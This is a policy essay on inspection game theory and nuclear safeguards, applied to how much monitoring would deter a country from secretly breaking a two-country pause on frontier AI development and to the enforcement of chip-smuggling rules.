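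The ticket model predicts that fines will exactly cover the cost of the checks, but Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus found that the frequency of checks was roughly what the model recommends, and suggests that habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors. Inspectors also took too little account of when and how often different passengers travel. Inspecting at the right average rate does not help much if violators can anticipate the inspections.

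### Announcing the inspection rate

An inspector can do better by announcing in advance how often it will visit and committing to that rate. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, pointed out that the inspectee can hardly do the same, since it would have to announce how often it will cheat after promising to comply.

In the example above, suppose the inspector announces that it will visit one-third of the time, which is no more often than before. The inspectee is then indifferent between cheating and complying, and a rate slightly above one-third makes complying strictly better. The inspectee therefore complies, and the inspector's average loss falls from 1.67 to 0.33, which is just the cost of its visits.

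*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) proves this for two-by-two games in general, provided that the inspector prefers compliance to cheating at the announced rate. Kolokoltsov and colleagues give a simple game in which this condition fails. The inspector gains 1 from catching a cheat, loses 2 from missing one, and loses 1 on a wasted visit. The individual gains 2 by cheating undetected and loses 1 if caught. In equilibrium the inspector visits two-thirds of the time, the individual cheats a quarter of the time, and the inspector loses 0.5 on average. If the inspector announced the two-thirds rate and got full compliance, it would lose 0.67. It would do better to announce slightly less than two-thirds and let the individual cheat every time, which would bring its loss close to zero.

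An agency funded by fines might prefer catching a violation to having none occur. Models of arms control usually assume that the inspector prefers compliance, because even a detected violation means that the treaty has failed to prevent one.

The harder problem is making the inspector's announcement credible. Once the inspectee complies, every visit finds nothing, and the inspector is tempted to skip some. Von Stengel imagines using a roulette wheel, or another random device whose odds both sides can check, to determine when to inspect. Without such a device, the announcement doesn't bind the inspector, and some cheating persists, as it does in the game without an announcement.

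### Few inspections over many periods

Hypothetical treaties often set a quota of visits instead of a rate. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of events, such as seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests. The inspected party can count the visits, so it knows how many remain.

The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. The inspectee may cheat once, gaining 1 if it succeeds and losing 1 if caught, and the inspector's payoffs are the opposite. If the inspector visits in period 1 and finds nothing, the inspectee can safely cheat in period 2. If the inspector waits, it will visit in period 2, so the inspectee can succeed only by cheating in period 1. The table shows the inspectee's payoffs.

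| | Inspector visits in period 1 | Inspector waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectee complies in period 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inspectee cheats in period 1 | −1 | 1 |

If the inspector visits in period 1 with probability p, the inspectee's expected payoff is p from complying at first and 1 − 2p from cheating at once, and the two are equal at p = 1/3. The same reasoning from the inspector's side gives a one-third chance that the inspectee cheats in period 1. The inspectee's average payoff is then 1/3. Over nine games, it will on average comply throughout in four, cheat successfully in four and get caught in one.

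Inspectors cover half the periods here, but this does not deter cheating because the inspectee sees when the visit has happened. If it could not see this, the inspector could toss a coin to choose between the two periods. Cheating would then be detected with probability one-half, which should deter it when G equals L, as it would gain nothing on average.

For n periods, m inspections and one possible violation, the inspectee's expected gain as a share of G is:

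**C(n−1, m) ÷ [C(n, 0)bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m)]**

Here b is L ÷ G, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Dresher solved the case b = 1, and von Stengel gave the version with other penalties.

| Periods | Inspections | Expected gain if L = G | Expected gain if L = 10 × G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 10 | 1 | 82% | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 64% | 15% |
| 10 | 5 | 20% | 0.05% |

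Five inspections in ten periods deter cheating better than one inspection in two periods. Both cover half the periods, but with five the inspectee has to wait much longer for the inspections to run out. But the inspectee's gain from cheating stays above zero as long as there are fewer inspections than periods, however large the penalty.

Von Stengel also lets the inspectee cheat several times, with a different reward each time. For example, the last in a series of thefts of nuclear material might be worth the most because it completes a bomb. He finds that the inspector's best strategy depends only on the number of periods and visits left and on the size of the penalty relative to the reward. The inspector therefore doesn't need to know how many violations have already succeeded, which it rarely does. Von Stengel shows that this result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional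 to the reward at stake.

Commitment helps in this game too, but only until the quota is used up. Suppose in the two-period case that a detected violation harms the inspector half as much as an undetected one. Without commitment, the inspectee cheats in seven games out of nine. If the inspector commits to the same one-third chance of visiting in period 1, the inspectee complies as long as a visit remains. It cheats only in period 2, in the one game in three where the visit came in period 1. The inspector therefore never detects a violation, but commitment still halves its average loss.

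The weakness comes from the fixed quota. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspection and use a public random device to choose the dates. If each period had an independent 50% chance of inspection, an inspectee with G equal to L would have nothing to gain from cheating in any period, whatever had happened before. The total number of inspections would be unpredictable, though.

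### How soon inspectors find the violation

In many agreements, a violation does more harm the longer it lasts. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models an extreme version, with a critical time after which detection is too late to meet the agreement's objectives. Avenhaus analyses a less extreme version, in which the violator's gain grows steadily until detection, reaching d after a full year, and the violator incurs a penalty b when caught. A thorough inspection at the end of each year finds any violation with certainty. If there are no other inspections, b must exceed d to deter violations.

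One extra inspection during the year can reduce the penalty needed. If the inspectee sees it happen, the best date is the middle of the year. A violator then goes undetected for at most six months, whether it starts in January or just after the visit, so a penalty of half of d is enough. If the inspectee cannot tell when the inspection happens, the inspector can choose a random date within roughly the first 63% of the year, and a penalty of 37% of d is enough.

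Hiding the extra inspection helps less when the inspection is unreliable. If it finds only half of the violations, the necessary penalty is 67% of d for a visible inspection and 61% for a hidden one.

### False alarms and missed violations

Real inspections also sometimes accuse the innocent. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as a statistical hypothesis test, extended to allow for the inspectee tampering with the data. The inspector must decide from this uncertain data whether to raise an alarm.

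False alarms make deterrence harder, because they lower the value of complying. If a compliant inspectee faces a false alarm with probability α, and each one costs it F, the condition in Avenhaus's model becomes:

**p ≥ (G + αF) ÷ (G + L)**

With G = 10, L = 20 and F = 6, a 10% false-alarm rate raises the threshold only from 33% to 35%, and a 50% rate raises it to 43%. The direct effect is small unless false accusations are frequent or very damaging.

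The larger difficulty is that an inspector usually cannot reduce both errors at once. Suppose it weighs containers on a scale whose measurement errors follow a normal distribution, and raises an alarm when a container is more than a set number of standard deviations too light. The table shows the results for different alarm levels.

| Alarm level (standard deviations) | False alarms per 1,000 honest containers | Chance of detecting a shortage of 2 standard deviations | Chance of detecting a shortage of 3 standard deviations |
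|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 84% | 98% |
| 2 | 23 | 50% | 84% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 16% | 50% |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets its threshold for flagging a shortage at three standard deviations (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021, *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*). This keeps false accusations rare, but a single measurement will miss many small shortages.

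Avenhaus shows that an inspector that announces its procedure should choose the alarm threshold that gives the fewest false alarms while still leaving the inspectee no better off cheating. A weaker penalty forces the inspector to accept many more false alarms. Suppose a single container has a shortage of three standard deviations, and the inspectee gains G = 10 from undetected cheating and loses F = 1 from a false alarm. If the inspectee loses L = 20 when caught cheating, the inspector can set the threshold at about 3.4 standard deviations and falsely accuse 0.03% of honest inspectees. If L is only 2, it has to lower the threshold to about 2.0, and the false-alarm rate rises to 2.1%, about 70 times as high.

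If the inspector makes no such commitment, the earlier problem returns. Checking an honest inspectee now risks a harmful false alarm, so the inspector sometimes prefers not to check, and the inspectee sometimes cheats. The rate of cheating again depends only on the inspector's payoffs and the accuracy of its tests.

### Inspecting a sample of sites

Inspectors with more sites than they can visit have to sample. If they choose n of N sites at random and r of the sites are in violation, the chance of visiting at least one violating site is:

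**detection probability = 1 − C(N−r, n) ÷ C(N, n)**

The chance that a random sample contains only honest sites is the number of such samples divided by the number of possible samples. With 100 sites and 10 visits, the chance of detection is 10% if one site is in violation and about 42% if five are. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every violation at the sites they visit. If they recognise a violation only half the time, the figures fall to 5% and 23%.

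The table combines the formula with the deterrence condition and shows how many of 100 sites inspectors need to visit.

| Detection probability wanted | Visits needed if 1 site is in violation | Visits needed if 5 sites are in violation |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (deters when L = 2 × G) | 34 | 8 |
| 50% (deters when L = G) | 50 | 13 |
| 83% (deters when L = G ÷ 5) | 84 | 30 |

Sampling works well against a violation that has to be spread over many sites and poorly against one that fits into a single site. The inspectee will choose the arrangement least likely to be detected. Bevill and colleagues explain that the IAEA reports the detection probability for the worst case, which might be a few containers with large shortages or many containers with small ones.

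Their example is a uranium enrichment plant with invented but realistic figures. It has 1,800 cylinders of three kinds, on which inspectors make 137 measurements. The violator's best plan is to take about four-fifths of the material it needs from a single cylinder of enriched uranium and the rest from the depleted uranium. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so they have an 8.8% chance of measuring the one the violator took from. Their measurements of the depleted uranium raise the total detection probability to 11.2%.

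Inspectors who cover several states also have to decide how to divide their effort. Kolokoltsov and colleagues summarise work by Avenhaus and Kilgour on two inspectees. If each extra unit of effort improves detection less than the one before, the inspector should spread its effort over both. If each extra unit improves detection more, for example because a half-finished inspection finds almost nothing, the inspector should pick one inspectee at random and inspect it thoroughly.

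The sampling formula applies only to sites on the inspectors' list. Inspectors could visit all 100 listed sites and still have no chance of detecting a secret site, like Iraq's undeclared buildings before 1991.

### Goals for nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspections are the longest-running application of these ideas. Their stated purpose is the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. That wording doesn't specify how much material is significant, how soon inspectors must detect its diversion, or with what probability.

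The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. How soon inspectors need to detect a diversion depends on the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal components for a weapon. The IAEA estimates this time by assuming that the state has already built and tested the necessary facilities.

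| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The traditional inspection goal for a facility has a quantity component and a timeliness component. To meet the quantity component, inspectors do enough work to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity over an accounting period. To meet the timeliness component, they check periodically during the year for a sudden diversion. By design, the goal does not cover a state that takes slightly less than a significant quantity.

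The required probability can be well below 100%. For fresh fuel, the IAEA gives the example of counting the items and checking them with a 50% chance of detecting gross defects (large amounts of missing material). More recent plans set a target for each step a state might take towards a weapon, such as the probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period. The IAEA can also reduce some routine inspections in states where it has found no sign of diversion or undeclared nuclear activity.

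By the basic condition, a 50% chance of detection deters a state that would lose at least as much from exposure as it would gain from success. The IAEA does not derive its detection targets from this condition, and its analysis of possible routes to a weapon makes no judgement about what a state intends. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) similarly separates detection from deterrence. In many of its models, an inspector who assumes that cheating will occur can use technical facts alone to find the inspection schedule that detects it soonest. To judge whether that schedule deters cheating, the inspector also needs to know what the state stands to gain and lose.

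### What the theory assumes

Most of these results assume that the inspector knows G and L. An inspector that misjudges them may fail to deter cheating. For example, if the inspector believes that L is 20 and aims for a detection probability of one-third, but the state expects to lose only 2, the state gains 6 on average by cheating. Deterrence also depends on what the inspectee believes the detection probability is, so an excellent secret source may catch a violator but won't deter one that doesn't suspect the source exists.

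The models also assume that the inspectee weighs these quantities and breaks the rule whenever it expects to gain by doing so. According to Avenhaus, officials have complained that analysts treat states that have ratified a treaty as potential cheats. He answers that nobody can show compliance to be a stable choice without working out what a state would gain by departing from it. This seems to justify the method, though it doesn't make the predictions accurate. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested a related model in the laboratory and found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted. If a model gives a threshold of 33%, compliance probably changes gradually on either side of it rather than all at once.

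Finally, a detected violator may escape punishment. If it suffers the loss L with probability s and otherwise keeps its gain, the condition applies to p × s instead of p. With G = 10 and L = 20, a 50% chance of punishment after detection doubles the necessary detection probability to two-thirds. If the chance of punishment is below one-third, even certain detection does not deter cheating.

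## Whether partial detection would deter cheating on an AI agreement

In the simplest inspection game above, a detection probability of one-third was enough to deter cheating, but that figure came from invented gains and losses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates a figure for a pause in frontier AI between two rival countries. Its payoffs are also invented, but its model adds how long a country has to respond once its rival starts cheating, and how that time changes as the pause goes on.

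### A pause between two rivals

In the model, one country leads in AI and the other is six months behind. Both agree to stop improving their models for 36 months while continuing safety research, and either can secretly break the pause. If the follower breaks it at the start, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models. Gan treats a response as too late once the follower has caught up, so the response window is 12 months if the leader can restart at once.

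The table shows what each outcome is worth to a country before it pays for monitoring.

| Outcome for the country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 to each country and that strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country.

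If a country cheats, monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of m per month. The chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is:

**detection probability = 1 − e^(−m × w)**

If the cheating is found in time, the rival restarts and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Compared with complying, the cheater gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so the basic deterrence condition requires a 32% chance of being caught (0.7 ÷ 2.2). Reaching that chance within 12 months takes about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring would take 31 months on average to expose a secret programme, but it would still deter one that needs 12 months to finish.

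Even so, a 32% chance of detection within a year is a demanding target by historical standards. The secret weapons programmes discussed earlier faced roughly a 7% chance of detection each year. At that rate, monitoring would deter the follower only if catching up took more than five years.

The follower progresses quickly mainly because ideas leak from the leader. In Gan's calibration, these leaks account for 81% of the follower's initial progress, and its own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. The covert project in *AI 2040* has a similar share of the legal projects' research compute, but by the rough extrapolation above, it would need seven to 26 years to do one year of their work without outside help. Gan's follower benefits from leaked ideas and only has to close a six-month gap. If nothing leaked, the model's formula would give it a window of about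 20 months, and a 20% yearly chance of discovery would be about enough to deter it. Better security at AI companies would therefore reduce how much inspection an agreement needs.

### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

At the 32% threshold, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. A stricter agreement could limit the share of breakouts that succeed to some level β, which requires m to be at least ln(1/β) ÷ w. For β = 5% and a 12-month window, m is about 0.25 findings a month, eight times the level needed for deterrence. The last column of the table uses Gan's assumed monitoring cost of 27 for each unit of m.

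| Share of breakouts that would succeed | Findings per month | Average time to a finding | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (just enough to deter) | 0.032 | 31 months | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.058 | 17 months | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.134 | 7 months | 3.6 |
| 5% | 0.250 | 4 months | 6.7 |

A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither would pay for the monitoring in any row below the first. The most monitoring they would pay for gives a 49% chance of detection. The monitoring cost is also an invented figure, but it would have to fall by more than three-quarters before either country would pay to meet the 5% target.

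Monitoring that only just deters cheating still leaves a cheater with a 68% chance of success. That doesn't matter if both governments see the payoffs as Gan does, because neither will cheat. But suppose there is a 10% chance that a government cheats anyway, because it values the prize more highly or underestimates its chance of being caught. The chance of a successful breakout is then 6.8% with this monitoring and 0.5% with the stricter kind.

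The right standard depends on what the agreement is for. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, makes the general point that total certainty is unobtainable, so governments have to ask how much evasion would matter militarily. A 6.8% risk might be tolerable in an agreement meant to avoid an expensive race, but it looks much worse in one meant to prevent an irreversible catastrophe.

### Why the window shrinks

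The pause stops AI progress but not the construction of data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the same programme runs twice as fast after a year. Because the leader's models stay frozen, a follower that starts cheating later has the same gap to close and needs less time to close it.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Cost to each country |
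|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

The detection probability needed to deter cheating stays at 32% throughout, but the time inspectors have to achieve it shrinks. At month 18.9 they have only 6.9 months, and monitoring costs as much as the pause is worth. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for monitoring.

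If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until the game stops applying at month 31.8, when too little of the pause is left for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. If the leader takes two months to restart, cooperation collapses at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the baseline monitoring cost.

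Plan A, the proposal in *AI 2040*, calls for a five-year pause, which would last well past all of these dates. In this model, the growth of compute causes the problem, so an agreement that also froze the stock of chips would keep the window constant. That is a decent argument for controlling chip production as well as training. Gan's own suggestion is to require both countries to do the same safety research, which makes the pause more valuable and extends cooperation to month 25.5.

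### Where the numbers come from

The model's description of the race comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by AI Futures Project about domestic regulation. The post puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. As an example, the group uses an 18-month "takeoff" between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. It puts the chance of AI takeover at 75% if the takeoff runs at full speed and about 40% with regulation. The group says it is highly uncertain about these takeoff and risk figures.

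Doubling the length of the takeoff to 36 months moves the last date for cooperation only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. The growth of compute and the cost of monitoring matter much more, and Gan assumed the values of both. Gan also set the leader's own response window at 12 months without deriving it. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

A "breakout" does not necessarily give the follower a lasting lead. If the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader's frozen models. But the leader then restarts with far more research capacity and still reaches the end of the takeoff first, at month 39.6. Catching up is decisive only if a country can use a temporary lead, for instance to attack or coerce its rival. If the winner is whoever finishes first, the follower has much less reason to cheat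 than the payoffs imply.

### Detection without a response

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection does not deter a violator that expects to gain more from cheating than it would lose after being caught. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes a 1961 article in which Iklé distinguished two types of military response. Restorative measures return the injured country to where it would have been without the treaty, while punitive measures go further and leave the violator worse off. Iklé thought restoration alone was a weak deterrent because a violator would gain if it escaped detection and break even if it was caught.

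Restarting the race is a restorative measure in this sense. It deters cheating in Gan's model because the follower prefers the pause to the race. If the follower valued the pause at 1.5 instead of 2.5, the detection probability needed to deter cheating would rise from 32% to 77%. With the pause still valued at 2.5, a punishment that left a caught cheater with zero instead of 1.0 would lower the necessary probability to 22%.

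Deterrence also depends on the leader responding to what it finds. If the leader restarts after only half of all timely findings, the detection probability needed to deter cheating doubles to 64%. Reaching that probability takes 0.084 findings a month, well above the 0.056 that either country would pay for.

History gives some reason to expect that countries would hesitate to respond to a violation they had detected. Iklé thought an injured country might not want to jeopardise more promising long-term policies, and that world opinion would soon forget the violation. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examines how countries responded to four violations, including the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. American satellites found that radar in 1983, but the Soviet Union did not admit until 1989 that it broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.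 A six-year dispute was tolerable for a radar, but it would be far too slow to stop a breakout that takes one year.

Roberts adds that many parties to a multilateral treaty are in no danger from a particular violation and have little interest in punishing it. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, for example, did little about North Korea. An agreement between two AI powers avoids some of this problem because the injured party has the means and motive to act.

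But the leader has less reason to restart the race if racing is very dangerous. In the basic game, a race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe, and restarting is worth 1.0 to the leader, compared with 0.6 for waiting. When Gan substitutes the risks from the simulated takeoff, in which a race from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat to race becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made racing survivable, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4. This suggests that the people most worried about AI, who are the most likely to want a pause, should also be the most doubtful of a threat to resume the race.

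Sabotage would avoid that difficulty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable the project, with anything from cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data centres. It argues that sabotage is easy enough that AI powers already face this threat. That seems plausible for declared data centres. A hidden project would be harder to sabotage, because evidence that it exists may not reveal where it is, and a site under a hydroelectric station would be difficult to destroy even once found.

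The AI Futures Project worries that if an agreement ends, a country could turn all its idle chips to AI development at once and advance extremely fast. It calls these chips "dry tinder". *AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" in response, so that a collapse of the agreement would harm both sides. This raises L, but it also gives a country that discovers cheating a reason to keep quiet.

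### Inspections that reveal too much

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the larger drawback is what inspectors learn. In their model, a deal works only if inspections make cheating visible enough to deter it without giving the inspecting side too great a military advantage. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, so the two sides make no deal even though both would save money by disarming.

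They find this trade-off in three different settings. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made it look as if Iraq still had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which governments could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered arms that each side could monitor from outside.

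AI inspections could be worse in this respect. An inspector who checks what a cluster is running may see secret algorithms, military applications or model weights. A rival can also learn from inspections which buildings to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues want more transparency into data centres as part of a system that relies on the threat of sabotage, and a government might well refuse that transparency because of the threat.

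In Gan's example, monitoring at the start of the pause takes away 0.86 of each country's gain of 1.5, leaving only 0.64. The example doesn't count any harm that inspections do to a country's security, and harm worth 0.64 would cancel the remaining gain.

Inspectors can choose methods that reveal less. Counting chips as they leave a factory doesn't reveal how anyone uses them. Limits that outsiders can check by satellite fit the Cold War pattern best. Satellite checks favour a high compute threshold, because smaller training runs can be housed in ordinary buildings. A high threshold is easier to agree on but permits more dangerous work. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems as auditors, since their operators can wipe their memories afterwards. That could considerably ease the trade-off between inspection and secrecy, but both governments would have to trust the same auditor and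 be sure that it kept no copy of the data it inspected.

### A prize too large to deter

Some people doubt that any penalty could match the value of winning. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the possible prize as a "strategic monopoly", in which one state gains complete dominance over its rivals. If the value of winning (G) is much larger than the penalty (L), the basic condition is met only if detection is nearly certain.

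Under Gan's payoffs, raising the value of strategic control from 4 to 10 raises the detection probability needed for deterrence from 32% to 54%. The needed probability never exceeds 70%, however high that value becomes, because a cheater caught in time returns to a race for control that it has only an even chance of winning. A higher value therefore increases both the gain from breaking out and the loss from being caught.

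The argument fails if a cheater who is caught can still get the prize. With a very large prize, the response must work at least 70% of the time to deter cheating, even if detection is certain. A project keeps most of its expected gain if inspectors find it only a week before it succeeds, or if nobody can reach it after it is found. When the prize is large, early detection and reliable responses therefore matter more than fines or sanctions, which would be trivial compared with the prize.

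Monitoring can also reduce the gain from cheating. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, analysed short-notice inspections of suspicious Soviet sites. American officials expected the Soviet Union to prevent such inspections from ever catching anything. Lippitz and Strait argued that inspections might still deter cheating, because they can lower its value as well as raise the chance of exposure. A covert AI project that has to stay small, underground and cut off from outside suppliers is worth less than one without these limits. If these precautions halved the gain from cheating in Gan's example, the necessary detection probability would fall from 32% to 19%.

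### Ambiguous findings

In Gan's model, every finding is true and public, so nobody disputes it. Real evidence is more likely to be an unexplained 75 MW of electricity demand or a warehouse with fewer servers than the paperwork lists. According to SIPRI, judging such evidence is subjective and cannot be separated from the political atmosphere.

American accusations have often failed to persuade even friendly governments. Roberts recalls the "Yellow Rain" affair, in which the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and many allies judged the evidence unreliable. But he also notes that other governments find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help punish anyone.

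As in the inspection games, false findings make deterrence harder. If each false finding ended the pause and started the race, a 10% chance of one within the window would raise the detection probability needed to deter cheating in Gan's example from 32% to 39%, and a 30% chance would raise it to 52%. False findings would do more harm to the agreement itself. With a 10% chance of one each year, a three-year pause in which nobody cheated would have a 27% chance of being ended by a false finding.

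Lippitz and Strait point out that only better monitoring can reduce false accusations and missed violations at the same time. A follow-up visit to the suspicious site is the obvious way to improve monitoring, but it uses up part of the response window. In Gan's model, a two-month delay for inspection and argument has the same effect as a two-month delay in restarting, and brings the end of cooperation forward by eight months.

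### Chip smuggling as a test

Epoch AI roughly estimates that 25% of chip smuggling has come to light, which is not far below 32%. Smuggling continued on a large scale, but that does not by itself show that partial detection fails to deter cheating.

Grunewald and Fist expect smuggling 100,000 chips to bring a profit of about $9,000 a chip. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, or about $70,000 for a $35,000 chip of the H100 generation. The basic condition then gives a threshold of 11%, so a 25% detection rate should have been more than enough. A B300 server, which uses the newest chips, costs roughly $500,000 in the United States and sells for nearly twice that in China. With a fine of $1 million, the threshold is 33%, so a 25% detection rate would be too low. These figures leave out smugglers' costs, which would lower the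 thresholds, and prison, which can be up to 20 years for a criminal violation.

For older chips, then, the maximum legal fines were high enough to deter smuggling, but only if smugglers expected to pay them. At a 25% detection rate, authorities would have to collect the maximum fine in almost half of all detected cases. Nothing suggests that they collect it nearly that often. Grunewald and Fist report that China's long history of smuggling American technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties, although several of the 2024 chip cases could each have brought fines of over $200 million. Journalists reported many of the cases behind the 25% figure, but press reports don't impose fines, and a shell company in Malaysia may have no assets left by the time authorities fine it.

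Enforcement is also poorly funded. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases, while the Commerce Department's export control agency had an annual enforcement budget of about $55 million. The agency's whole budget was $191 million in 2025, and the White House asked Congress for $313 million for the following year.

The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded in 2026 that deterrence was failing because criminal violations are hard to prove, caps keep civil fines low and resources are lacking. It said that companies treat penalties as a cost of doing business. Its report also includes a counterexample in Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, which agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over exports to a Chinese military university. But unlike most smugglers, Cadence had assets and a reputation to protect in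 the United States.

Even when punishment comes, it is slow. The broker who pleaded guilty in the Supermicro case will be sentenced more than two years after the alleged shipments. The buyers face no penalty because trading restricted chips is legal inside China.

Nobody knows how many chips would have reached China without enforcement, but the near-doubling of the price suggests that it had some effect, because smugglers want to be paid for the risk and trouble. Partial deterrence of this kind slows a trade and makes it more expensive. That may be worth having for export controls, but it would be of little use under an agreement that a few hundred hidden chips could break.

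Smugglers are an imperfect guide to states, because some differences make states easier to deter and others make them harder. When one smuggler quits, the price rises and another takes over, but nobody replaces a government that decides against cheating because of the risk. Smugglers also gain nothing from export controls, whereas a state that signs an agreement presumably values what it gets in return and would lose that by cheating. However, a state can order its officials to keep quiet, hide a project on its own territory and survive sanctions that would bankrupt a company. It may also care more about what it could gain by cheating than any smuggler cares about money.

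The rates also cover different periods, since Gan's 32% is for a response within 12 months and Epoch AI's 25% has no time limit. Smuggling is therefore weak evidence about whether a 32% chance of a timely response would restrain China, but it is better evidence that detection rates alone are a poor guide to deterrence when punishment is late, uncertain or aimed at the wrong people.

### Certainty and severity

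Daniel Nagin's 2013 criminology review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more effectively than the severity of the punishment, and that lengthening sentences that are already long adds little deterrence. Under the basic condition, by contrast, a government can make up for a low detection probability with a harsher penalty, because a 10% chance of losing 90 is as bad as a 90% chance of losing 10.

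Tax research gives a similar picture. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. People reported more income after receiving a letter threatening an audit, and more still if the letter said the audit was certain rather than 50% likely. The type of income made a larger difference. People hardly ever cheated on wages, which their employers reported separately to the tax office, but often did on income that only they reported. Factory records of chip shipments could serve the same purpose as employers' reports, which is a good reason to register chips at the factory instead of relying on owners' declarations.

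Grunewald and Fist's proposal for whistleblower rewards would also make detection more likely, because any accomplice could report a smuggler. The rewards would be modeled on those of the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and has collected at least $7 billion with their help since 2011. A covert state project involves more people than most smuggling operations, but a reward would be worth little to an informant who had no safe way to leave the country.

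These findings come from burglars and taxpayers, who often have little idea what the penalties are. Governments have lawyers and intelligence services, so they may respond to severity more than individuals do. But a country that punishes cheating by restarting an AI race, bombing a data centre or cutting off trade with a major power also does itself serious harm, unlike a court that imposes a long sentence. The harsher the threatened response, the less likely a rival is to believe it. A milder response that starts automatically within weeks of a finding of cheating, such as suspending chip deliveries, might deter more than a harsher one that needs a president's approval.
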